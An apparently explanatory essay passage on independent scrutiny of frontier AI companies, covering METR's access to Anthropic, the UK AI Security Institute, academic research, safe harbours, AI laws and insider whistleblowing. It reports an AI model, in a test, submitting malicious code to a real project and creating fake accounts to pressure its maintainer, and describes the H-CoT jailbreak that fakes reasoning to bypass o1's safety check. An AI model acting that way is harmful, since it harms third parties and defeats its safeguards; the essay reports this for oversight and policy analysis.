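METR's reliance on companies for access is harder to diversify. It acknowledged in the November assessment that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was more specific about how relationships with companies had affected an earlier pilot. The evaluators had set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. They stood by their conclusions. A careful reviewer might leave out such claims anyway, so a reader cannot tell whether an omission reflects caution or a wish to stay on good terms with the company.

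Job offers create another conflict of interest, so higher pay at companies can affect outside scrutiny even when the evaluator does not leave. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a building with company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's risk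 reports show that it is willing to criticise the company in public. The objection about authority remains, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it disliked.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. For a separate review published in October, OpenAI gave one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee three weeks to attack the system that monitors its internal AI agents.

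### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it depends on companies to share unreleased models voluntarily. Taxpayers fund it, so it has less reason than a nonprofit to worry about donors, but ministers can change its priorities. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or free speech.

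A company may give a government body access that it would refuse a professor. In July 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and with the safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real harm and published its account in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

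This embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, so it is good evidence that a public evaluator can publish bad news. The institute can still withhold details for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot know which tests it never mentions. The institute also helps fund METR, so the two are not completely separate checks on the companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Professor with a public grant |
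|---|---|---|---|
| Question | METR, if Anthropic provides the data | The institute, within ministers' priorities | The professor |
| Access | Anthropic decides | Companies decide | Open-weight models and paid interfaces |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | The institute decides, with some details withheld | The professor |
| Money | Donors, governments and free model use | Taxpayers | Taxpayers |

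### What universities add

A professor could not have discovered the 1.97 figure. Moving a few university researchers to METR or the institute might therefore improve scrutiny of what happens inside companies. But these organisations can examine only a few things at a time. METR's *Updates* list eight reviews between March and early November 2026 that each covered a single company's models or practices. Six were of Anthropic, which gave reviewers the most access, and two were of OpenAI. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes METR as saying that it and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development.

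Universities have far more safety researchers than METR has staff, but few of them currently check companies' claims, as the tiny number of conference papers on auditing shows. Universities could do much more outside review than they do now, though a fall in doctoral places would reduce that capacity.

Academics can also publish studies that others can repeat. In *H-CoT*, a February 2025 study led from Duke University, Martin Kuo and colleagues tested models that reason about safety before deciding whether to answer. OpenAI had presented such reasoning as a way to make models harder to misuse. Its o1 model at first refused about 98% of dangerous requests that the researchers had disguised as teaching material. When the researchers added text imitating the reasoning that o1 showed users once it had decided to help, the model skipped its safety check and its refusal rate fell below 2%.

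Kuo and colleagues needed only the access that customers have, and OpenAI could not redact their evidence. Other groups could try the same attack on other models. But the study could not show how OpenAI had trained o1 or whether its staff already knew of the weakness.

A tenured professor who publishes something a company dislikes risks losing credits and perhaps a future grant, but keeps the job. METR risks losing the access on which much of its work depends. Tenure also lets professors study subjects outside the evaluators' missions. METR concentrates on whether developers could lose control of AI, so it is unlikely to spend a year on whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. A few professors will choose such questions badly, but one may find a problem that no company or evaluator thought to look for.

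### Rights of access in law

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but only the European rules come close to giving outsiders a right of access.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model, over 4,000 times as many as each *Deep Ignorance* model needed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use independent evaluators, according to the National Law Review. They don't have to give any particular evaluator access. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. *Frontier AI safety regulations*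 (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises SB 53 and similar rules for company staff.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A professor who studies AI accidents may therefore learn little from the reports. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law.

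New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it gave nobody any access in late 2026. The version the legislature first passed required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety protocols, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, although New York will require incident reports within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed and Meta has refused to sign. For the riskiest models, signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators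 before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

The code also normally bars a signatory from delaying publication of an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. This is much better for the evaluator than Anthropic's right to permanently redact METR's evidence, but the rule covers tests of released models and would not have entitled METR to publish Anthropic's internal research data.

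In the United States, companies including Anthropic have also pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge may encourage more reviews, but it does not let a rejected researcher appeal.

### Protection for good-faith testers

Companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, but a safety test may require it. If a researcher runs such a test without an agreement, the company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one model has good reason to avoid a test that might lead to a ban.

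*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, and universities or other independent bodies might decide who qualifies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom the state's governor convened, supported a similar safe harbour, modelled on protections for people who look for security flaws in software. It is difficult to tell researchers from criminals posing as researchers. Independent vetting would help, though it could favour researchers at well-known universities over unknown students.

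The European code includes a safe harbour for evaluators who follow its conditions, but SB 53 has none for outsiders. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research of this kind from the ban on breaking digital locks, largely because it thought companies' control of their own platforms was the main obstacle. A safe harbour would cost taxpayers almost nothing and would help researchers who have no other way to negotiate with a company.

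### People inside the companies

Employees can see more than these outsiders. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

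The public can learn from a resignation that an insider is alarmed, but usually doesn't learn enough to judge whether the alarm is justified. Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because outsiders rely on the kind of report he wrote. But it is one person's account of a large company, and confidentiality agreements limit how much evidence a former employee can provide.

SB 53 protects employees who report serious danger or violations of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must report to the authorities or to certain people within the company, so the protection does not cover open letters or newspaper interviews. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

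On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who founded LawZero, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving, since a safety researcher who quits can speak more freely, stops lending the company credibility and may strengthen an outside organisation. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and presumably knew better than most outsiders which records were worth asking for.

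The case for staying at a company is that employees have the most access and influence. A METR reviewer can criticise a risk report, but an Anthropic researcher can object to it before publication or change how the next model is trained. Someone less worried about safety might also replace a researcher who leaves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. Some employees can evidently speak publicly about the risks, though a senior researcher can probably do so more safely than a new recruit.

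Whether a worried employee can accomplish more by staying at a company depends largely on whether the company acts on internal objections. If it mostly overrules them, the employee's presence makes the company look safer than it is. Outsiders can seldom tell how often a company overrules objections, because companies don't publish the ones they reject.

Whether people who care about safety work at AI companies also matters to outside reviewers. METR's assessment relied on about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, who could explain what the internal figures meant. If everyone who cared about safety left, METR would gain potential recruits but might find fewer people inside willing to answer its questions candidly.
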